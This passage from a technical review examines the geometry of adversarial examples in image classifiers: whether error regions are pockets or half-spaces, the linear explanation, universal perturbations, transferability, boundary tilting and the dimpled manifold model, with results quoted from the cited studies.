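| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 |
| RBF, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | not measured |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | not measured |

The curved classifiers were more accurate and harder to fool. Fawzi and his co-authors did not run the random test on the RBF versions because these often assign only "small pockets" of the space to one category and everything else to the other. Pockets can therefore occur in a trained classifier. The narrow RBF version was the most robust of the five, even though the 2013 paper had proposed pockets as the reason networks are fragile.

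The random perturbations test the √n argument, which the same paper proved for linear classifiers. With a flat boundary and 784 pixels, 1% of random perturbations should cross once they are about 28/2.33 = 12 times as long as the shortest perturbation that crosses. The measured ratio for the linear SVM is 12. It is about 11 for the quadratic version and about 10 for the cubic, so at these distances their boundaries gave results close to those of a flat one.

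Fawzi and his co-authors disagreed with Goodfellow and colleagues about the cause of adversarial examples. They blamed classifiers that are too inflexible for their task, and illustrated this with images that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the pixels, but a change of length a√n, where n is the number of pixels, then fools it. With 2 × 2 images and a = 0.05, that length is 0.1. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's orientation, and fooling it takes a change of length 0.71 however small a is. The 2 × 2 images have only four pixels, so the linear classifier's weakness here comes from relying on a small difference in brightness rather than from thousands of tiny changes adding up.

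### Are most arbitrary inputs errors?

In his article on misconceptions, Goodfellow called it a myth that adversarial examples are hard to find and occur in small pockets. He went further than the half-space view, writing that "most arbitrary points in space are misclassified", and mentioned a network that had labelled roughly 70% of random noise images as horses with high confidence.

In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues called inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes "rubbish class" examples. They gave several classifiers noise images whose pixel values had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any class a probability above one half.

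| Classifier | Noise images counted as errors | Average confidence in those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| The same, with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Softmax classifier, MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0% | none |

The differences between a linear model's logits keep growing with distance from the data, so high confidence is expected there. An RBF network's responses fade with distance, which fits its score of zero. But the softmax classifier, the only exactly linear model in the table, made fewer confident errors than the maxout network, so how steeply the logits change must matter as well as how linear they are.

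Errors that form half-spaces can fill most of the space if there are many categories. With only one wrong category, half of all directions never reach an error. Far out along a random direction, a linear classifier picks the category whose score rises fastest that way. If there are ten categories and they are alike, it picks the correct one in only a tenth of all directions, and the rest end in an error. Each wrong category still has its own half-space, where it scores higher than the correct one, and the union of the nine covers most of the space. With the thousand categories of ImageNet, the correct share would be about a thousandth.

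Real categories differ in how often a network assigns noise to them. Of the MNIST maxout network's errors on noise, 45.3% were classified as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were classified as frogs, and no noise image was classified as an airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck. An image of a frog might therefore keep its label when moved in nearly half of all directions, and an image of a ship in almost none.

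These results do not conflict with the 2013 finding that errors near a digit are rare, because the noise images are much further away. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an MNIST image a distance of about 2.8, and the small sigmoid network made no errors at that noise level. The noise images of 2014 have a length of about 28, which is also the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. Only about a third of their pixel values fall in the permitted range from 0 to 1, so "most arbitrary points" refers mainly to points that are not valid images.

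### How far the evidence for linearity goes

The linear explanation was influential for years. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) still counted it among the dominant hypotheses, while *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) listed it among the early hypotheses that newer work had moved beyond.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation directly. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and they wrote a program that finds every point where a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to the next. They applied it to the line between an image and its FGSM counterpart, which would stay within one piece if the network were exactly linear there. The line crossed many pieces, and in one set of tests the median line crossed 1.36 times as many per unit of length as a line in a random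 direction. The network could still be almost linear if its gradient changed little from piece to piece, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. These differed by more than 250% on average, and they concluded that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

A 250% change in the gradient need not make FGSM fail, but it is a serious problem for the half-space view. FGSM succeeds if the score keeps rising along η, which depends only on the gradient's component along η. Suppose the gradient gains a component 2.5 times its original length, perpendicular to both η and the original gradient. The gradient has changed by 250%, but the slope along η is unchanged, so the single step still works as planned. However, the gradient now points 68 degrees away from its original direction. A decision boundary is perpendicular to the gradient of the difference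 between the two leading scores. If that gradient turned this far, the boundary would lie at a very different angle from the one predicted by the linear approximation at the image.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines in input space, which makes them more linear. This is evidence against the view that ordinary networks are fragile because they are too linear, since we would then expect robust networks to be less linear. The result is still consistent with the εmn formula, because a very linear network can be robust if its slopes, and hence m, are small.

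A successful single step also cannot establish how wide the error region is. If the errors filled only a narrow tube that began just beyond the boundary and ran along η, FGSM would still succeed, and the trace along that line would still show one long unbroken stretch of errors, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed. Transfer makes a very narrow tube unlikely, because perturbations made for other models point in other directions and often work too. The half-space view is a much stronger claim. If an MNIST digit's nearest error lies 1.6 away across a flat boundary, every perturbation of length 7 within about 77 degrees of the direction to that error should cause an error, which a single line through the image cannot test.

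## 2015–2018: measuring how far error regions extend

From 2015, several groups tested many directions at once instead of a single line through an image. Their results are easiest to interpret when compared with what the same measurement would give if the boundary were perfectly flat.

### Noise around adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle's *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reasoned that random noise should easily move an adversarial image out of a thin pocket, but not out of a large region. They tested logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a network with 146,523 input values, on ImageNet. For each classifier they made 125 adversarial images, using a search for the shortest perturbation. They then added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image and to its original, 100 times at each noise level, and counted how many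 copies kept their label. The noise ranged from roughly 0.2 to 5.7 times the length of the adversarial perturbation.

To get the benchmark, suppose that an adversarial image lies at depth t beyond a flat boundary and that the noise has standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise along the normal can carry the image back across, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The image therefore returns to the correct side with probability

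Φ(−t/σ).

If the error region is a half-space and an image lies σ past its boundary, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ returns 16% of noisy copies to the correct side. For an image right on the boundary, half return, however faint the noise. A search for the shortest perturbation stops just past the boundary, so an adversarial image that reverts under faint noise need not be in a pocket. Strong noise is more informative, because it never returns more than half the copies from a half-space, whereas noise much longer than a pocket is wide would take nearly every copy out of it.

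Tabacof and Valle found that removing adversarial images completely from their wrong labels took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation. They concluded that many adversarial images inhabit "relatively dense regions" rather than isolated points. The unaltered images kept their labels much better under noise, which they took as a sign that adversarial regions are less well behaved than correct ones. But a flat boundary would produce the same asymmetry. If the noise has the same length d as the adversarial perturbation, its standard deviation in each of the n input dimensions is about d/√n. The original image is then about √n standard deviations from the boundary, which is 28 for MNIST and 383 for OverFeat, while the adversarial image is very close to the boundary.

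The logistic classifier is a useful control because its errors fill half-spaces. A larger share of its adversarial images than of the convolutional network's returned to the correct label under weak noise, and a larger share stayed adversarial under strong noise. Both results fit the benchmark, and the first confirms that adversarial images can be fragile even when errors don't fill pockets. The convolutional network's smaller share under strong noise suggests that its error regions are not quite half-spaces at several times the distance d, but this is not conclusive, because a noisy copy that loses its adversarial label may have moved to a third label that is also wrong.

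Tabacof and Valle also found adversarial images more stable on ImageNet than on MNIST. The difference may be partly due to dimension. Suppose both boundaries are flat, the search overshoots them by 1% of d, and the noise is again as long as the perturbation. The image is then 3.8σ past the boundary for OverFeat but only 0.28σ past it for an MNIST classifier, so about 0.006% of noisy copies cross back in the first case and 39% in the second.

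One OverFeat result fits a single flat boundary less well. In almost every experiment, the noisy copies either all kept their label or all lost it. A flat boundary would leave at least half of an adversarial image's copies on the wrong side. But with a thousand categories, the copies could have moved from one wrong label to another.

### Two-dimensional slices

David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow mapped cross-sections of the input space in a 2016 book chapter, *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*. Each map shows the plane spanned by two perpendicular directions through an image, with every point coloured by the label the network gives it. Goodfellow presented the chapter to students at Berkeley in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016). Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2019) include the chapter's maps, some along adversarial directions and some along random ones.

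Suppose the boundary is flat. If one of the two directions is its normal, the map shows a straight edge at distance d, with errors everywhere beyond it. If both directions are random, the edge is typically about d√(n/2) away. For a CIFAR-10 image that is 39 times d, so a map drawn at the scale of d shows no errors. An empty random map is therefore not evidence for pockets. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) cited the chapter as showing that adversarial examples form a dense space of at least two dimensions. This rules out a narrow tube, which a single line could not do, at least in the planes that the maps cover.

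Fawzi and colleagues drew similar cross-sections for three classifiers, using the shortest perturbation they could find as one direction and a random direction as the other. The boundary between any two categories was nearly straight, with sharp corners only where a third category met the two. But a random direction mixes thousands of others, so a boundary that bends strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest will look straight in nearly every such cross-section.

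### The nearest error in a random subspace

Fawzi and colleagues' main experiment covered many more dimensions. They had proved that, for flat and gently curved boundaries, the nearest error within a random subspace of m dimensions is about √(n/m) times d away. To test this rule, they chose a random subspace for each of 1,000 images per network, searched it for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, and divided that perturbation's length by the predicted length. In the table, LeNet is a small convolutional network, and VGG-F and VGG-19 are larger ones.

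| Network | m = n/4 (predicted 2d) | m = n/16 (predicted 4d) | m = n/64 (predicted 8d) | m = n/100 (predicted 10d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Each figure is the average ratio of the measured distance to the predicted one, so 1.00 means exact agreement.

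The measured distances stay within 10% of those predicted for a flat boundary, out to ten times d. Some of the small excess comes from the random choice of subspace. On MNIST, a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions has only about eight, so even a perfectly flat boundary would give an average ratio of about 1.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The measured standard deviation for LeNet was 0.34. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the subspaces are larger and chance matters less, so the excess there may mean that the boundary bends slightly away from the image or that the search missed some closer errors.

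A single small pocket cannot produce these numbers. If all the errors near an image lay in one ball, with its nearest point at distance d, a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions would typically miss the ball unless the ball's radius was at least about 200d. Many scattered pockets could put an error in every subspace, but there is no obvious reason why the nearest errors would then lie at 2d, 4d, 8d and 10d.

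The experiment records where a path first meets an error, not how far the errors continue, so a thin layer of errors behind a flat boundary would give the same results. The theorem shows that a flat enough boundary implies the √(n/m) rule, but the rule does not imply a flat boundary. For m = n/100, the proof requires a radius of curvature of at least 500 times d. Fawzi and colleagues considered curvature in the full space difficult to measure and relied on their two-dimensional sections instead.

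Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended the test from average distances to the success rate of attacks at every perturbation size. They ran projected gradient descent inside random subspaces on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where they attacked a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. If a classifier is linear, an adversary who may alter each pixel by at most ε can change its score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights on those pixels. An adversary limited to a tenth of the pixels has only about a tenth of that sum to work with, and so needs about ten times the ε. Under an l2 limit the factor is √10. When Godfrey and colleagues rescaled the perturbation sizes by the factors expected for a linear classifier, the success curves for different subspaces nearly coincided.

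They took this as further support for the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions. The result supports the scaling rule well, because one formula fitted two ways of measuring size and three datasets. But it is still limited as evidence about the shape of error regions, because random subspaces again average over any strongly curved directions.

### One perturbation for most images

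The experiments so far looked at the surroundings of one image at a time. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one perturbation could change a network's label for most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images and builds up a perturbation v. Whenever v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest vector that makes v succeed, then shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit.

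They used 10,000 ImageNet training images and a max-norm limit of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, then tested the result on 50,000 other images. The last column of the table gives the results for a single perturbation made for VGG-19.

| Network tested | Labels changed by its own universal perturbation | Labels changed by VGG-19's |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
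| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |

These figures count changed labels, whether or not the original label was right, so they are not exactly error rates. Still, small pockets seem unlikely to explain them, because tens of thousands of images would each need a pocket at the same offset, and networks with different designs would need many of the same pockets.

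The result is less surprising if the error regions are half-spaces, because v then does not have to point along any image's normal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also made universal perturbations with an l2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. They estimated that a random perturbation would need a length of about 20,000 to change a typical label. Dividing that by √n (about 390) gives a length of about 50 for the shortest perturbation, which points along the normal. The universal perturbation is about 40 times as long, so it can cross a flat boundary at any angle up to 88.6 degrees from the normal.

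That angle is still rare among random directions. Random perturbations of length 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels, compared with about 85% for the universal perturbation. The normals near different images must therefore have something in common. To find out what, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest perturbations for many images and extracted the 100 directions that best captured them. A random perturbation of length 2,000 within the subspace spanned by these directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images.

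The measured 38% is close to what flat boundaries would give. If every normal lay entirely in the subspace, a random direction there would typically have a cosine of 0.1 with it, and about 40% of directions would exceed the required 0.025. But the same calculation predicts almost no changed labels for fully random perturbations, and the measured figure was 10%. Some images must lie much closer to the boundary than a distance of 50, or the boundary must bend towards them, so the agreement at 38% may be partly luck. A later explanation of universal perturbations relies on shared directions in which the boundary curves.

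With two categories and a flat boundary, a fixed perturbation v that pushes one category into error moves the other further from the boundary on its correct side. This limit does not apply with a thousand categories. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations sent most images to a few "dominant labels", and they suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the image space. The perturbations were also far from unique. Five of them, made for GoogLeNet from the same images in different orders, had cosines of at most 0.1 with each other. Further training of VGG-F on images with universal perturbations lowered the share of images whose labels changed only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and after another round the share was 80.0%.

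### Counting perpendicular directions

Tramèr and colleagues tried to measure the width of an error region. For each image, they looked for the largest set of mutually perpendicular perturbations that each caused an error. The space these perturbations span is called an adversarial subspace.

For a flat boundary, school geometry gives the answer. Let d be the distance to the boundary and ε the permitted length of a perturbation. A perturbation of length ε reaches the boundary if the cosine of its angle to the normal is at least d/ε. Now take k perpendicular perturbations. By Pythagoras, the squares of their cosines with the normal add up to at most 1:

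cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ ≤ 1.

Each term is at least (d/ε)², so k cannot exceed (ε/d)². The limit is attainable, because one can arrange k perpendicular directions evenly around the normal so that each has a cosine of 1/√k. A flat boundary therefore admits exactly

⌊(ε/d)²⌋

perpendicular directions, where the brackets mean rounding down, up to a maximum of n. If the permitted length is ten times the distance, there are 100.

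This is Lemma 1 of Tramèr and colleagues, with their α equal to d/ε. They applied the lemma to the loss, requiring each perturbation to raise the loss by at least γ. The correct value is α = γ/(ε‖g‖), where g is the loss gradient. The fraction is inverted in the paper, and the informal remark there that the count falls as ε grows has the same mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST with perturbations of length 5. For each of two pairs of networks, they built the directions from the first network's gradient and then tested them on the second.

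| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the first network, average | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the second | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Sampled points in the spanned space that fool the first | 99% | 80% |
| Sampled points that fool the second | 89% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable images, they found more than 200 directions. These counts are strong evidence against thin pockets, which would not extend in dozens of perpendicular directions. But the paper's summary, that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions, is easy to misread. A half-space has all n dimensions, yet if its boundary were at distance d, the method would find only (ε/d)² directions in it. Doubling ε would quadruple the count without any change to the error region. The count largely reflects how near the boundary is, since flat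 boundaries at distances of 0.75 and 1.28 would give the averages of 44 and 15.

The method also does not guarantee exactly perpendicular perturbations, because Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, which can change the angles. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) enforced both perpendicularity and the pixel range during the search and still found nearby errors along fifty perpendicular directions for CIFAR-10 images.

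A 99% success rate for sampled points is impossible if the errors fill one half-space and the points are drawn evenly from a full linear subspace. If a perturbation r leads into a half-space that excludes the original image, −r leads away from it, so errors of this kind can make up at most half of the subspace. For directions that only just reach the boundary, the share would be about 16%.

Tramèr and colleagues do not state how they drew the points. If they combined the directions using only positive coefficients, a flat boundary would make every point an error, because such a combination, scaled to length 5, has a cosine of at least 1/√k with the normal. The 99% would then fit a half-space very well. If they also used negative coefficients, errors must lie on both sides of the image, which would fit the 2014 picture of a small correct region surrounded by errors.

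Some of these points may not be errors, because a perturbation of length 5 may change what the digit is. The Georgia Tech slides compare three perturbations with an l2 length of 3.96: one turns the image into a different true class, one is random and leaves the class unchanged, and one turns the image into rubbish. Perturbations built from a network's gradient are less likely to change the digit than those that deliberately draw another one, but it is less safe to assume that the true label stays the same here than for the short perturbations of 2013.

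Two of Tramèr and colleagues' less successful methods are also relevant to the linear argument. One looked for errors only within the linear piece of the network that contains the image. For the shallower fully connected network, it found an error for 93% of images, but only about 2.6 perpendicular directions on average. For the deeper one, it found no errors within length 5, although a single gradient step always succeeded. The deeper network's errors therefore lay beyond the piece where it is exactly linear, and the gradient step worked because the slope changed little enough along the way. The other method, which used a network with smooth units, added a curvature term to the linear approximation of the loss. The best perturbation was still almost parallel to the gradient.

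### How far apart different models' boundaries lie

Tramèr and colleagues then measured how closely the boundaries of different models agree. They trained a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST. From each test image they moved in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input that the model put in another class. In each direction they recorded where each model's label changed.

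For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. In the adversarial direction, the neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the boundary of a second, ordinary network was 0.32 from the first. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 is much longer than these distances combined, which helps explain why lengthening the perturbations in 2013 made so many more of them transfer. The support vector machine was an exception. When it was the model under attack, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, which Tramèr and colleagues attributed to how their version handled ten categories.

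Perturbations made without using any model also caused errors. In a test of telling 3s from 7s, each image was moved a distance of 4 in the direction from the average image of its own class to that of the other. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Different models evidently share error directions because they respond to the same differences in the data.

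Tramèr and colleagues altered the digits to test whether accurate but fragile models always share adversarial examples. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can classify perfectly by multiplying the two pixels. Both models remained easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. On the unaltered digits, more than 60% had transferred. A model can therefore have errors near its inputs, and even errors that fill a half-space as the linear model's do, without its adversarial examples transferring to another model.

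### Other meanings of dimension

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) used "dimension" in another sense, to describe how quickly the number of neighbouring data points grows with distance from an input. If the points lie on a flat sheet, doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours, and if they fill a solid, eight times as many. The local intrinsic dimensionality is the exponent of this growth. The paper calculated it from the outputs of a network's hidden layers and proposed using it to characterise the regions that different attacks reach.

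Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested the proposal on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reported that the measure had limitations when they varied the network's confidence in its mistakes, and that it was ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network. This is a problem for detecting attacks with this measure, but it matters less for the dispute over pockets and half-spaces, because the measure describes how data points crowd around an input inside the network. Any error region with positive volume, whether a pocket or a half-space, has n dimensions in the input space, however the points are crowded.

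*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimated how many directions the region a network assigns to a whole category spreads over, using nine ImageNet categories and a range of models trained to resist attacks. In the more robust models, these regions spread over fewer directions and lay further from random noise images. This fits the idea that ordinary networks are fragile because the region for each wrong category comes close to almost every input, although a correlation across models doesn't establish which property causes the other.

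*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines whether each decision region is in one piece. In a simply connected region, a path joins any two points and any loop can shrink to a point without leaving the region. If the region that a network labels "ostrich" is simply connected, an altered photograph of a bus with that label cannot be in an isolated pocket, because a path of inputs labeled "ostrich" connects it to photographs of real ostriches. However, experiments can check only a finite number of paths and loops, and a path may run through a corridor too narrow to hit with random noise.

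## 2016–2021: explanations from the boundary's position relative to the data

The measurements up to 2018 suggest that error regions look roughly like half-spaces close to an image. But a linear classifier whose boundary is far from every image also has errors that fill half-spaces, and small changes to an image would not cause them. Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that linearity alone therefore cannot explain why the nearest errors are so close. They and several later groups tried to explain this by where training puts the boundary relative to the data.

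### Do more pixels make a classifier easier to fool?

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that an adversary can change a linear score by up to εmn, which grows with the number of pixel values n. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score itself grows just as fast if the added pixels and weights resemble the old ones, so the ratio of the adversary's change to the score stays the same.

For example, replacing each pixel with four copies doubles an image's width and height. If each copy gets a quarter of the original weight, a pixel value xᵢ with weight wᵢ now contributes 4 × (wᵢ/4)xᵢ = wᵢxᵢ, so every image keeps its score. An adversary who may change each value by ε can move that contribution by 4 × ε|wᵢ|/4 = ε|wᵢ|, the same as before. The classifier is therefore exactly as easy to fool, even though the images have four times as many pixels.

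Random noise does become weaker, because noise with a standard deviation of σ moves the score by about σ‖w‖, and the new weight vector is half as long as the old one. Extra dimensions therefore widen the gap between the effects of random and worst-case changes without making the worst case worse.

Tanay and Griffin ran a similar test on linear SVMs that told 3s from 7s, using MNIST digits at 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged versions at 200 × 200. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took perturbations with an l2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The l2 length of the same visible change grows in proportion to the image's width, so 4.6 at the small size is equivalent to about 33 at the large one. Enlarging the digits therefore made almost no difference to how visible the perturbations had to be.

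Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, reached the opposite conclusion for neural networks. Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, which engineers scale so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. For a unit with n inputs, the weights are typically about 1/√n in size. Putting m = 1/√n into εmn gives ε√n, while the score stays about the same size. They proved that this √n growth holds for nearly all standard feedforward networks at the start of training. The proof assumes that the weights are uncorrelated with mean zero, and that each ReLU switches off half its inputs regardless of the weights.

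Those assumptions fail once training begins, so they tested whether the growth also occurs in trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size. But the summed absolute slopes of the loss, which correspond to mn in a network, still grew in proportion to √n, and the networks trained on larger images were easier to fool.

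The disagreement is over how training divides weight among the copies of a pixel. The four copies are equal in every enlarged image, so the score depends only on the sum of their weights. An adversary can change each copy separately, so the largest change it can make to the score depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Weights of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and (1, −1, 1, 0) both add up to 1, so they give every enlarged image the same score. But the absolute values add up to 1 for the even weights and 3 for the uneven ones, so the adversary can change the score three times as much when the weights are uneven.

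A penalty on the length of the weight vector favours the even split, because it is the shortest vector with that sum. SVMs normally have such a penalty, which probably explains why enlarging the digits did not affect them. Plain gradient descent does not favour it. In a linear model, gradient descent changes the weights of the four copies by the same amount at every step, because the copies have the same value, so differences left by the random initial weights never go away. Convolutional networks are more complicated, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong enough adversarial training, which alters the copies separately, removed the dependence on n. More pixels can make a classifier more vulnerable, and ordinary training does little to prevent this.

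Their experiments also support the half-space view at small distances. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways, the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how often an attack limited to 0.5% of the pixel range succeeded, as expected if the networks are nearly linear over such distances.

### Boundary tilting

The difference between two copies of a pixel is zero in every natural image. A classifier can put weight on that difference without losing accuracy, but an adversary can then change its output by making the copies differ. Tanay and Griffin's explanation, boundary tilting, applies this idea to any direction in which the data hardly vary.

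Let x measure position along the line that joins the average images of two classes, with zero at the midpoint, and let z measure position along a perpendicular direction in which all the images have the value 0. A classifier can simply use the sign of x. Its boundary is then x = 0, and its normal lies along the line between the averages. Now tilt the boundary so that its normal makes an angle θ with that line:

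x cos θ + z sin θ = 0.

Every image has z = 0, so the sign of the left-hand side is still the sign of x, and every label stays the same. But an image on the line at a distance D from the midpoint is now only

D cos θ

from the boundary. At 60 degrees that is half of D, and at 85 degrees it is 0.087D. The shortest path to an error now runs almost entirely along z, so the altered image hardly moves towards the other class.

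Small variation along z changes this only slightly. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case in which the data follow a bell curve and their variance along z is a millionth of that along x. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of 0.2% of the images, while the distance D cos θ shrinks to about a sixth of its value at 9 degrees.

The errors beyond a tilted boundary still fill a half-space. Tilting is therefore consistent with the half-space view, and it adds an explanation that view lacked for why the half-space begins near the data.

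Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM gave the left half no weight and weighted the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an adversary must turn the whole right half mid-grey, a change with an l2 length of 35, and the resulting image is halfway between the classes. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM with suitable regularisation, which allows some training errors in return for a wider margin, hardly changed. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every noise image by tilting its boundary, and a barely visible perturbation was enough to make it misclassify an image.

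They also varied the regularisation on 3s and 7s. The table's last column gives the distance from a class average to the boundary, as a fraction of the distance along the line between the averages.

| Linear SVM | Angle θ | cos θ |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white halves, 5% noise images, regularised | 2.9° | 0.999 |
| The same, without regularisation | 87° | 0.05 |
| 3s and 7s, strongest regularisation | 4.3° | 0.997 |
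| 3s and 7s, weakest regularisation | 83° | 0.13 |
| 3s and 7s, each pixel normalised before training | 85.5° | 0.08 |

On the unscaled digits, test errors were lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. With weaker regularisation, training errors fell towards zero, test errors rose, and the boundary tilted along directions in which the digits vary little. It never tilted along directions with no variation, because doing so cannot help fit the training data.

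Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks are fragile for the same reason, and that adversarial examples are therefore a symptom of overfitting. Their main evidence is that perturbations fooling the unregularised SVMs look faint and noisy, like those fooling GoogLeNet, whereas perturbations fooling well-regularised SVMs look like a blurred difference between a 3 and a 7. This resemblance is weak evidence about networks with millions of weights. The last row of the table also fits the conjecture poorly. Normalising the pixels lowered the test error to 1.2% but still left the boundary steeply tilted, so a classifier can evidently become more accurate and more fragile at once.

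### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a version of this idea for curved boundaries. They argued that the boundary lies almost flat against the data manifold, which we can picture as a thin sheet, rather than cutting through it like a wall between cats and dogs. The boundary passes just below the cats and just above the dogs, with shallow dimples where it crosses from one side of the sheet to the other.

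They described training as two phases. In the first, training pushes an initially random boundary towards the images it misclassifies, so the boundary soon lies close to the sheet. In the second, training bends the boundary slightly around groups of images to classify them correctly. If the score changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, shallow dimples are enough, and they are easier to learn than deep ones. The same steepness lets an adversary change an image's classification by moving it a short way off the sheet.

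The clearest evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer of 4,000 units, trained on points along a line in a plane or on a flat sheet in three dimensions. Plots of the boundary at successive stages of training show it approaching the data and then developing dimples. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell over the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But as they noted, the distance was already small before training, so the clinging phase is much less distinct there.

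They also tested on real images whether errors lie off the manifold. They trained autoencoders to compress images into a few numbers and used the directions in which the decoder's output could vary as the manifold's local directions. They then ran the PGD search three times on each image, once without restriction, once only along the manifold, and once only perpendicular to it.

For comparison, if the boundary were flat and its orientation were unrelated to the manifold's directions, restricting an adversary to k of n dimensions should multiply the distance to an error by √(n/k). Fawzi and colleagues tested this rule in random subspaces.

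| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the manifold | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Distance along the manifold, relative to unrestricted PGD | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Prediction for a random subspace of that size | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Distance perpendicular to it, relative to unrestricted PGD | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Prediction for a random subspace of that size | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

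Shamir and colleagues presented the large gap between the two kinds of distance as support for their model, but most of the gap follows from counting dimensions. On MNIST and ImageNet, errors were closer along the manifold than in a random subspace of the same dimension. Only the CIFAR-10 results showed a preference for leaving the manifold. Measuring how much of each unrestricted perturbation lay along the manifold gave the same pattern. Shamir and colleagues suggested that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it, but this does not explain the ImageNet result.

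The autoencoders are another weakness. Their copies were on average 2.1, 7.9 and 38.8 away from the original MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, while the nearest adversarial examples were about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15 away. If the approximate manifold is farther from an image than the nearest adversarial example is, its local directions may be wrong.

The perturbations give the model some support. The part that lay along the manifold often made sense to a person. In turning an 8 into a 2, for example, it changed the loops of the 8 as if to open them, and in turning an aeroplane into a ship, it coloured the grass blue. The part perpendicular to the manifold looked like noise and caused nearly all the change in the scores.

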